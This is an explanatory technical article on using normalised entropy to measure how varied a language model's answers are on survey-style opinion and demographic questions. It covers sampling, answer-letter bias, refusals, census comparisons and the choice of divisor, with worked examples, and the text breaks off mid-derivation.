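# Normalised entropy as a measure of how varied a language model's answers are on opinion and demographic questions

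## What is normalised entropy, and what does it say about a set of answers?

Normalised entropy measures how evenly a set of answers is spread over a list of possible answers. It runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when all the answers on the list are equally common. In the 1960s, ecologists were applying it to species and social statisticians were applying it to survey respondents. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and measure how evenly the replies are spread, or ask it to name singers or scientists and measure how evenly those people are spread across nationalities, ethnicities and home regions.

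Part of the interest comes from social science, where some researchers use models in place of survey respondents because interviewing people is expensive and some groups are hard to reach. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, point out that surveys are used to measure the whole distribution of answers, not just the most likely one. If 60 of every 100 people agree with a statement and a model agrees 100 times out of 100, the model matches the majority, but its answers don't represent the other 40 people.

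Models also influence which people and views their users come across. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked models in English for artists to listen to and got mostly Americans. They argue that such narrow lists deprive artists and academics from elsewhere of exposure. They don't think variety is always good, because few people want a chatbot with a range of views on whether murder is okay. For their agree-or-disagree test, they kept only statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with.

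### Why one question gets different answers

Suppose we give a model a statement from that test, "It's wrong to keep your health a secret", 100 times and ask for one word, "agree" or "disagree". If 90 replies are "agree" and 10 are "disagree", the variation has to come from the way a model produces text, because the question was the same every time.

At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If "agree" has probability 0.9 and "disagree" has 0.1, about nine in ten replies will be "agree".

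The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 1.3, the value Wang and colleagues used for high-temperature sampling, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9^(1/1.3), or about 5.4 to 1, and the 90/10 split becomes roughly 84/16. At 0.5, the odds grow to 81 to 1, and the split is close to 99/1. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token every time, so 100 repetitions give 100 identical replies.

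The answer distribution is the share or probability of each possible answer to one question. It depends on the model, its training, the sampling settings and the wording of the prompt. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a survey question much as a document containing that question might. An instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, is a base model trained further to follow instructions or to suit human preferences.

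### From shares to a score

Entropy starts from the idea that a rare answer is more surprising than a common one. It assigns each answer a surprise of −ln p, where p is the answer's share and ln is the natural logarithm. An answer with a 90% share has a surprise of 0.105, and one with a 10% share has a surprise of 2.303. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs:

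H = −Σ p ln p

An answer that never occurs contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the 90/10 split the sum is

H = (0.9 × 0.1054) + (0.1 × 2.3026) = 0.0948 + 0.2303 = 0.325 nats

On its own, 0.325 is hard to read, because the largest possible entropy grows with the number of options. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that introduced this measure of information, noted that for a given number of options the entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely. With m options that greatest value is ln m. Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by a stated maximum, here ln 2 = 0.693:

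0.325 ÷ 0.693 = 0.469

For a 50/50 split, each answer contributes 0.5 × 0.693, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. Dividing by the maximum entropy for two options, also 0.693 nats, gives a normalised entropy of exactly 1. The right divisor is less obvious when there are few answers or the list of options is open-ended. Measuring entropy in bits (base 2) instead of nats gives the same normalised score, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies the entropy and the divisor by the same constant.

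The effective number of answers is often easier to picture than either of these. It is the exponential of the entropy, e^H, which equals the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. For the 90/10 split it is e^0.325 = 1.38, so the replies are closer in variety to a single answer than to two equally common ones.

| Split between two answers | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective number of answers |
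|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 1.06 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.469 | 1.38 |
| 80/20 | 0.500 | 0.722 | 1.65 |
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0.881 | 1.84 |
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.971 | 1.96 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 1 | 2 |

The score does not rise evenly as the replies become more divided. If 100 replies are all "agree", changing one to "disagree" raises the score from 0 to 0.081. Changing ten replies to move from a 60/40 split to 50/50 raises it by only 0.029. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a lopsided split of about 89/11, and a 60/40 split, which would count as a landslide in most elections, scores 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

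The case for the effective number comes from ecology, where species take the place of answers. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost argues that entropy is an index of diversity just as a sphere's radius is an index of its volume. The two rise together, but substituting one for the other gives wrong results. Biologists would call a community of 16 equally common species twice as diverse as a community of eight. Its effective number of species is also twice as large (16 versus 8), but its entropy is only 1.33 times as large (2.77 versus 2.08 nats). Jost credits the term "effective number of species" to Robert MacArthur's work of 1965.

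By contrast, both communities have a normalised entropy of 1, because dividing by the maximum removes the effect of the number of categories and leaves only evenness. Anyone who knows the number of options, m, can still recover the effective number. When the divisor is ln m, the effective number is m raised to the power of the normalised entropy. For two options and a normalised entropy of 0.469, this gives 2^0.469, or 1.38 as before.

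### Relabelling, averaging and the even split

Swapping the answers changes nothing. A model that agrees 90 times and disagrees 10 times has the same entropy as one that disagrees 90 times and agrees 10 times, because the formula contains the shares and not the names attached to them. Two models can hold opposite views and get identical scores. (For the same reason entropy takes no account of the order of a scale such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".)

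When a researcher averages several answer distributions over the same options, the entropy of the average is at least as large as the average of their entropies. The two are equal only when the distributions are identical. For example, if one wording of a question gives 90% agreement and another gives 10%, each distribution has an entropy of 0.325 nats and a normalised score of 0.469. Their average is 50/50, which has a score of 1. If one wording always yields "agree" and the other always yields "disagree", the separate scores are 0 and the combined score is still 1.

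Shannon's proof uses the entropy of the pair, H(x, y), where x is the wording and y is the answer. This equals H(x), the entropy of the wording, plus the average entropy of the answers within each wording. It is also at most H(x) + H(y), with equality only if wording and answer are independent. Subtracting H(x) from both expressions shows that the average entropy within wordings is at most H(y), the entropy of the answers taken together. Learning which wording produced a reply therefore can't, on average, make the reply harder to guess. The difference between H(y) and the average entropy within wordings is the amount of information the wording gives about the answer. In the 90/10 and 10/90 example, it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

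Researchers often combine a model's answers across prompts before measuring how varied they are. Wang and colleagues pool answers, counting together the responses to one question asked in English, Chinese and Japanese. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues average a model's answers over different orders of the options, to cancel any preference for, say, the option labelled A. There may be good reasons for either method, but the normalised entropy of the combined answers can be high even when each of the separate distributions is narrow.

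Normalised entropy is also a distance in disguise, the distance from an even split. The usual measure of how far one distribution P lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its share under P divided by its share under the other distribution, weight that by its share under P, and add up. If the other distribution is the uniform one, U, every option has a share of 1/m, and

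KL(P‖U) = Σ p ln(p ÷ (1/m))

= Σ p ln p + Σ p ln m

= −H + ln m

= ln m × (1 − H/ln m)

The third line follows from the second because the shares add up to 1. The bracket in the last line is one minus the normalised entropy, so the divergence from uniform is that quantity times ln m.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues print this identity with a different factor. They have the number of options itself, where the derivation gives its logarithm. The 90/10 split settles which is right. Computed directly, the divergence is

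0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The logarithmic factor gives the correct value, 0.693 × (1 − 0.469) = 0.368. The printed factor gives 2 × 0.531 = 1.062, which is too large to be a divergence from uniform over two options, since the maximum, reached when all the answers agree, is ln 2 = 0.693. The error looks like a slip in a side remark. It doesn't affect the paper's comparisons between models and census data, which are defined by the divergence itself and don't depend on the identity, but converting published entropies into divergences requires the logarithm.

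The identity also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the divergence is measured from the uniform distribution to the 90/10 split, with the even shares as weights, it is 0.511 nats and the identity doesn't hold.

### Where the measure came from

Shannon was working on telegraphs and telephones, and wanted to measure how much choice goes into producing a message. He required the measure to vary smoothly with the probabilities and to grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. He also required that when one choice is broken into two successive ones, the total equal the sum of the parts, each weighted by how often that choice arises. His example of the last requirement uses probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which could describe survey replies. If half the replies disagree, a third agree for one reason and a sixth agree for another, the entropy of the three answers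 is 1.011 nats. The split between agreeing and disagreeing accounts for 0.693. The choice of reason has an entropy of 0.637 but arises only half the time, so it adds the remaining 0.318.

Shannon proved that only −Σ p log p, up to a choice of unit, meets all the requirements. But he played the theorem down, writing that the real justification of such definitions would "reside in their implications". It seems right to judge entropy the same way when applying it to survey answers, because the theorem doesn't show that entropy captures what people mean by a variety of opinion.

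The same paper defines normalised entropy under the name "relative entropy", as the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest it could have with the same symbols. Shannon estimated this ratio at about one half for ordinary English. The name is now confusing because many authors use "relative entropy" for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, when measured against an even split, rises as normalised entropy falls.

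The ratio had reached opinion research by the 1960s. Wilcox (1967) wrote *Indices of Qualitative Variation* for analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who studied American public opinion on defence policy. Many of their questions had answers with no natural order, so the standard deviation and related measures did not apply. Wilcox wanted indices that ran from 0 to 1 whatever the number of respondents or categories, reaching 0 only when everyone gave the same answer and 1 only when every category had equal numbers. One of the seven he described, HREL, is entropy divided by its maximum, which he took from communications engineering. He explained that entropy in bits is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to guess somebody's answer. Agresti and Agresti (1978), in *Statistical Analysis of Qualitative Variation*, had similar data in mind, including race, ethnicity, religious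 affiliation and party preference. Nationality and ethnicity, two of the attributes that researchers now count in models' lists of names, also have no natural order.

Ecologists call the ratio Pielou's evenness, after a 1966 paper by E. C. Pielou, and use the number of species in place of the number of options. They have argued about it ever since. *Evenness indices once again* opens with a complaint about an "embarrassment of riches" and tabulates Pielou's ratio beside several other indices that also run from 0 to 1. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) shows one source of the dispute. When a community's effective number of species is exactly half the actual number, Pielou's ratio is 0.5 for four species, 0.75 for 16, and 0.89 for 512.

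Ecologists still disagree about evenness. Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, finds that evenness indices react too strongly to the most common species and replicate poorly within the same community, and recommends fitting explicit models of abundance instead. Chisholm (2026), in *The Usefulness of Evenness*, defends the concept but recommends two other metrics, Hill evenness and mean pairwise similarity. An agree-or-disagree question avoids some of these problems because its options are few and fixed in advance. A count of nationalities is closer to the ecologists' situation, with many possible categories and no agreed number of them.

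## Where do the answer probabilities come from, and how far does the question's format shape them?

To get answer shares from a model, a researcher can read its probabilities for the option letters, ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask the model to write out percentages. These methods can give very different normalised entropy scores for the same model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked six instruction-tuned models to answer opinion questions as a member of a particular group would. People's own answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.751. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored about 0.09 when measured by letter probabilities (0.665 below the human average) and about 0.83 when measured by written percentages (0.076 above it).

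### Reading the option letters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced what became the usual way of surveying models. They turned 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans into a test called OpinionQA and gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt contained a question, its options labelled with letters, and the word "Answer:". The researchers measured the probability of each letter directly as the next token, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1.

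One of their examples asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, gave the four letters log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating the first two gives 0.549 and 0.449. The other two come to about two in a million between them. Rescaling gives 0.550 and 0.450, so

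H = (0.550 × 0.598) + (0.450 × 0.798) = 0.329 + 0.359 = 0.688 nats

0.688 ÷ ln 4 = 0.688 ÷ 1.386 = 0.496

The model splits almost evenly between two of the four options, so its normalised entropy is about half the maximum. But Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. With four options, a probability of 0.99 limits the normalised entropy to 0.048, even if the other three split the remaining 0.01 equally.

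Letter entropy describes a single step of text generation. If a model always began its reply with one of the answer letters, its letter entropy would equal the entropy of its answers over infinitely many samples at temperature 1. Many models don't, and rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 hides this. In the gun example, the letters held 99.8% of the probability, so rescaling changed little. But if A has a probability of 0.27, B has 0.03, and openings such as "Sure" or "As an AI" share the other 0.70, rescaling gives a 90/10 split and a normalised entropy of 0.469, the same as for a model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

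Obtaining the probabilities causes smaller problems. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so they gave any missing answer letter either the leftover probability or the smallest probability returned, whichever was lower. Liu and colleagues normally requested probabilities at temperature 0, but at that setting DeepSeek-V4-Flash put all the probability on one option, which would have made its entropy 0 on every question. They therefore queried that model at temperature 1.

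For models that write out their reasoning before answering, researchers must also decide where to read the probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, read them at the first token after the reasoning, but the reasoning may already have determined the answer by then. As with separate wordings of a question, the entropy of the letter probabilities after each piece of reasoning is on average no higher than the entropy of the final answers over many runs. It could be 0 in every run even if half the runs ended in "agree" and half in "disagree".

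### Counting replies

Repeated sampling doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and it reflects whatever the model does before it answers. The entropy of the sampled answers measures how much they vary at a given temperature. Answers from instruction-tuned models often vary little.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of a person and a five-option question from OpinionQA. They repeated the request 50 times at temperature 1 for each of 100 combinations of person and question. In 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum, or 0.09 × 1.609 = 0.145 nats, which gives an effective number of 1.16 answers.

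A detailed description might justify a predictable answer, so the paper's artificial tests are better evidence. When told to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o output A in all 200 calls. A higher temperature would not have corrected the tests with the most lopsided probabilities, where the leading token's log odds over the runner-up exceeded 14. Temperature divides log odds, and a 70/30 split has log odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so a gap of 14 would need a temperature of 14 ÷ 0.847 = 16.5, but the interface allows at most 2.

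Jang and colleagues also compared three smaller instruction-tuned models with their base models. They measured the distance between requested and actual shares on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20 and the instruction-tuned versions 0.34 to 0.54. Even the base models were not good samplers, since all three failed on the two targets with five unequal options.

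Later models also repeat their answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, collected 33 answers to each question from each model, using two orderings of the options. For 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same.

### Asking for percentages

A model can also write a whole distribution in one reply, for example 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that such written percentages matched human survey answers better than letter probabilities did. They called the difference between describing a distribution and producing one the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Later comparisons mostly agree. On OpinionQA, Jang and colleagues found that the distance from the human answers was 0.22 for written percentages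 and 0.46 for single answers collected from 100 simulated people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), written percentages were also much closer to people's answers in two large surveys. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency, except in models trained specifically on behavioural data. *SimBench* (2025) uses letter probabilities for base models and written percentages for instruction-tuned ones.

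How accurately a model predicts people's answers is separate from how varied its own answers are. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", so the entropy of the reply estimates how much people disagree. A model can write "50% agree, 50% disagree", which has a normalised entropy of 1, and still answer "agree" every time someone asks it the question.

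A model's probabilities for the answer letters often differ from the percentages it writes out. Liu and colleagues compared the two in three open models, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. When the prompt named a country to imitate, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the most probable letter on 37% of questions. When it named no country, the models' average entropy ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities and from 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages.

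The difference can be larger still when the question is open-ended. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B chose destinations for flights from Indianapolis. Three hundred requests for a single destination produced two different airports. One request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 airports, with an entropy of 3.97 to 4.25 bits (2.75 to 2.95 nats), equivalent to an effective number of about 16 to 19 destinations. The single-destination result is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know which airports users would hear about.

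Percentages that a model writes out also need cleaning. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks for the percentages three times and averages them, rescales any that don't add up to 100%, and discards invalid replies. Averaging the distributions can raise the entropy, as averaging across different wordings did.

### Refusals and written answers

Some replies don't fit any option. Santurkar and colleagues left the "Refused" option out when they rescaled, and reported its probability separately. Researchers who collect written replies usually discard those they can't match to an option. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), where people and models did the same rating task, 0.2% to 0.8% of people's responses were invalid. Base models produced invalid replies significantly more often than instruction-tuned ones, often because they kept writing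 text instead of giving a number.

Discarding can change the score considerably. Suppose 100 replies contain 45 "agree", 5 "disagree" and 50 refusals. Without the refusals, the split is 90/10 and the normalised entropy 0.469. If refusal counts as a third answer, the entropy is

H = (0.45 × 0.799) + (0.05 × 2.996) + (0.50 × 0.693) = 0.359 + 0.150 + 0.347 = 0.856 nats

and dividing by ln 3 = 1.099 gives 0.779. Neither figure is wrong, but the first describes only half of the replies, so it needs the refusal rate beside it.

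Letter probabilities can miss refusals. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1% to 2% in models trained on human feedback. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had six instruction-tuned models write replies to 414 OpinionQA questions and trained a classifier to sort the replies into options. The smallest model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, refused about half the time. The two studies tested different models, so the method explains only part of the difference. But Wang, Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods within each model. The most probable letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the small Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

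Refusals caused some of these mismatches. Others arose because a chatbot may start with a word such as "Sure", in which case the letter probabilities at the first token describe a reply the model was not going to give. The prompt could also distort the letter probabilities. When it included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. When the prompt had no sample question and only an instruction to start with a single letter, the most probable letter was C 32.1% of the time.

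The same paper uses entropy to measure instability. Wang, Ma and colleagues asked each question with the options in ten different orders, took the model's top answer each time, and calculated the entropy of the ten answers. A model that chose the same option regardless of its position would score 0. Under the loosest instruction, the small Llama 2 model scored 1.19 by letters and 0.41 by written answers. Some of the written answers' apparent stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses all ten times also scores 0. For Mixtral, another of the six models, the written answers were less stable than the letters (0.68 against 0.52).

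In a follow-up on multiple-choice knowledge questions, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that the advantage of written answers depended on how often they disagreed with the letters. For Google's Gemma 7B, with a mismatch rate of 56.8%, shuffling the options gave an entropy of 0.60 nats by letters and 0.39 by text. For Mistral 7B, with a mismatch rate of 10.2%, both were 0.36. (The paper reports bits, here converted to nats.)

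The choice of method still matters with more recent models. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million survey responses from ten open models of the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They presented each question with and without option letters, and in original and reversed order, then measured agreement between the four versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when answers were taken from first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options. The token-based methods also produced more invalid responses, especially with reasoning models.

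### The census study

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of how format affects normalised entropy. Using the letter method, they asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, age, race, education, health insurance, employment and income. They then compared the results with the Bureau's records for about 3.2 million people. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and Llama 3 (2024).

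When the options were in the survey's own order, entropy depended much more on the model than on the question. The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. Their answers about sex divide almost evenly, for example, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A given base model had similar entropy on both questions. Across base models, entropy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, whatever the question was about.

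The researchers suspected the labels were responsible. They reordered the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer was sometimes labelled A. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options, at most 5,000 orders for questions with more options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. They defined A-bias as the average probability of choosing A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. With two options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a model whose choices don't depend on the letters has an A-bias of 0.

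All the models had substantial A-bias, and instruction tuning did not remove it. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A almost regardless of the question. This explains the pattern in the original order, since a small model that nearly always picks A has an entropy close to 0 on every question.

"A" was also the first option in these tests, so further experiments on some of the base models shuffled letters and positions separately. Both affected the answers, but the letter usually had more effect, especially in small models. The researchers guessed that models give "A" more probability because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, another common opening word, and the small models switched to favouring I. Using labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias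 somewhat but increased the effect of position.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next averaged each model's answer distribution over the different orders to get the order-adjusted response. For base models, its normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question and was no longer related to model size. For instruction-tuned models, the entropy varied more from question to question but was still generally higher than that of the census answers.

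More varied answers did not match the population better. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, every model's adjusted responses were closer on average to an even split than to the US population or that of any state. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Instruction tuning did not consistently improve the match, though it seemed to help the largest models.

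These results cast doubt on a popular use of surveys, which is to work out which group of people a model best represents. If a model's answers are close to even on every question, it will appear to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Take a model that splits 50/50, one group that splits 60/40 and another that splits 90/10. The divergence from the model to the first group is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.091 + 0.112 = 0.020 nats

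and to the second it is 0.511 nats, about 25 times as large. The model appears to represent the first group far better, although it has no particular connection with either.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the states in the census data, and in the American and international opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, and that models in general poorly represented widowed people and those aged 65 or over. In the same data, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, and the poorly matched groups had the least even. Before the averaging, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the trend in the American opinion surveys.

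A similar effect appears in a newer model that wrote out percentages. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers matched the percentages written by OLMo 3.1 32B. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, so a completely even distribution scores 0.863 out of 1 for similarity to Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States. OLMo's percentages scored 0.888 for Mongolia.

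The census findings changed little when the researchers tried eight variations of the prompt on the models with public weights, including questions in the second person and an interview format. They also had models fill in the whole questionnaire, with each answer included in the prompt for the next question. A classifier could tell the resulting records from real census records more than 90% of the time for every model.

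### What averaging over orders does to the score

A model that always picks option A will agree with a statement whenever "agree" is labelled A and disagree whenever "disagree" is. The normalised entropy is 0 for each order, but 1 for the average of the two answer distributions. The same happens with two wordings that always draw opposite answers.

The table compares this model with three others. The third column of figures gives the mean of the normalised entropies in the two orders, and the last column gives the normalised entropy of the averaged distribution.

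| Model | "Agree" when it is option A | "Agree" when it is option B | Mean score within orders | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Splits evenly in both orders | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards agreeing and towards A | 95% | 65% | 0.610 | 0.722 |

An order-adjusted score near 1 can be read in two ways. Averaging over the option orders may have removed a bias, which is why survey researchers vary the order of options between respondents, and shown that the model favours no answer for its content. Or the option's letter may have decided the answer, so there was no opinion to measure. In that case, the even split comes from the researchers' shuffling and would have appeared whatever the question was.

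The scores within each order help to separate these cases. Scores that are also near 1 mean the model divides its probability evenly, while scores near 0 mean the letter or position determines the answer. The census study seems to contain both cases. Its smallest base models had strong A-bias and low entropy before averaging, which fits the second case. The larger base models often had entropies near 1 in the original order, so averaging had less to change. Both kinds of model score about 1 after adjustment, so the adjusted score alone doesn't distinguish them.

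Averaging over option orders can also raise the score when a model leans towards one answer. In the last row of the table, the odds of agreeing are 19 to 1 when "agree" is option A and 1.86 to 1 when it is option B. If the label A multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor, the underlying odds are √(19 × 1.86) = 5.94 to 1, and the factor is 3.2. Odds of 5.94 to 1 mean 85.6% agreement and a normalised entropy of 0.595. Averaging the probabilities gives 80% and 0.722 instead. Real biases may not follow the fixed-factor assumption, but the example shows that averaging estimates how a model answers over a mixture of orders, which is not necessarily how it would answer without letter bias.

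It therefore seems best to publish the mean score within orders next to the adjusted one. The difference between them, multiplied by ln m for m options, is the information that the order gives about the answer. This is the full 0.693 nats for the model that always picks A, and 0.112 × 0.693 = 0.078 nats for the one in the last row.

### Order effects in newer models

Most of the models in the census study are now several generations old, and not all models share the bias towards A. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. Small models can still be very sensitive to answer order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of systems built on Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to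 1. The researchers used the reversed scale for half of their samples, which balances the two orders but mixes answers from both.

In some newer models, the effects of option order are small on average. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports an overall pull of 2.1 percentage points towards the first option. The main exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23.3 points, towards the last option in yes-or-no questions but towards the first when it restated its view in open text. Small averages can also hide changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options of 1,402 ambiguous questions that included an "unknown" option. One fixed rotation would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite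 answer depending on option order. Normalised entropy is usually calculated question by question, so these switches matter even when they cancel out overall.

Researchers still disagree about whether the options' letters or their positions cause most of the bias. *GYROval* (2026) concludes from this disagreement that reordering the options is the only remedy available for commercial models whose interfaces return only text.

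Reordering the answers does not remove every effect of format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action, with "yes" listed first or second. Other versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. This let Huang separate bias towards a position, word or label from bias towards the affirmative verdict itself, and measure each on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias.

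Every combination of model and reasoning setting showed at least one of these effects, but the mix varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word once the order was balanced, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest such pull Huang found. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small effects of every kind.

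A tendency to agree matters for agree-or-disagree questions because swapping the positions of "agree" and "disagree" doesn't remove it. Researchers could cancel it by also asking about the opposite statement, recoding those answers and averaging the two sets. But a model that agrees with everything would then have a normalised entropy of 0 on each statement and 1 on the average, just like the model that always picks A.

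## What should the entropy be divided by, and how do the listed options change the score?

Suppose a model names 30 singers, of whom 12 are American, 9 British, 6 Korean and 3 Nigerian. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = (0.4 × 0.916) + (0.3 × 1.204) + (0.2 × 1.609) + (0.1 × 2.303) = 1.280 nats

This gives an effective number of 3.6 countries. The normalised entropy is 0.92, 0.38 or 0.24, depending on which maximum the researcher divides by. The table uses a common list of 195 countries, the United Nations' 193 members and two observer states.

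| Divisor | Value (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the number of countries named | ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.923 |
| Log of the number of names | ln 30 = 3.401 | 0.376 |
| Log of the number of countries on the list | ln 195 = 5.273 | 0.243 |

### Dividing by the number of options

When researchers fix the options in advance, they usually divide by ln m, where m is the number of options. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach*, proves that this is the maximum from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

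H = Σ p ln(1/p) ≤ ln(Σ p × 1/p) = ln(number of options used) ≤ ln m

The first inequality becomes an equality only if all the options used are equally common, and the second only if every option is used. A score below 1 can therefore mean that the answers are uneven, that some options were never used, or both.

Adding an option that the model never picks lowers the score. A 50/50 split between "agree" and "disagree" scores 1 when those are the only options. With a third, unused option, the entropy is still 0.693 nats, but the score falls to 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 0.631. With three unused options, it falls to 0.431. The model's answers are the same in each case, and the effective number stays at 2.

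Dividing by ln m, where m is the number of listed options, puts all questions on the same range, from 0 to 1. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this purpose, to find the questions in American and German surveys on which people disagree most and least. The paper applies it only to questions whose options have no natural order. But equal scores on two questions don't imply equal numbers of views. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 2^0.5 = 1.4 equally common answers when there are two options, and to 10^0.5 = 3.2 when there are ten.

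An "other" category also counts towards m. *MAxBench* (2026), a test of methods for locating concepts inside language models, sorts the animals that a model mentions into six classes plus "other", and divides the entropy by ln 7. A model that mentioned the six classes equally often, and nothing else, would score ln 6 ÷ ln 7 = 0.921. To score 1, it would also have to mention unclassified creatures, such as dragons, as often as it mentioned mammals or any other class.

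### Splitting and merging options

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write four options for each statement in their agree-or-disagree test, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each with a reason. For "It is wrong to do drugs", the reasons for agreeing were addiction and impaired judgement, and the reasons for disagreeing were personal freedom and spiritual or medicinal use. The researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Reason entropy counts the four options separately, while agreement entropy (which they also call valence entropy) combines the two agreeing options and the two disagreeing options.

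The chain rule connects the two. A reply's share of the total is the share of its side multiplied by the share of its reason within that side. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprise of a reply is the surprise of its side plus the surprise of its reason given that side. Averaging over all replies gives

H(reasons) = H(agreement) + Σ (share of each side × entropy of the reasons within it)

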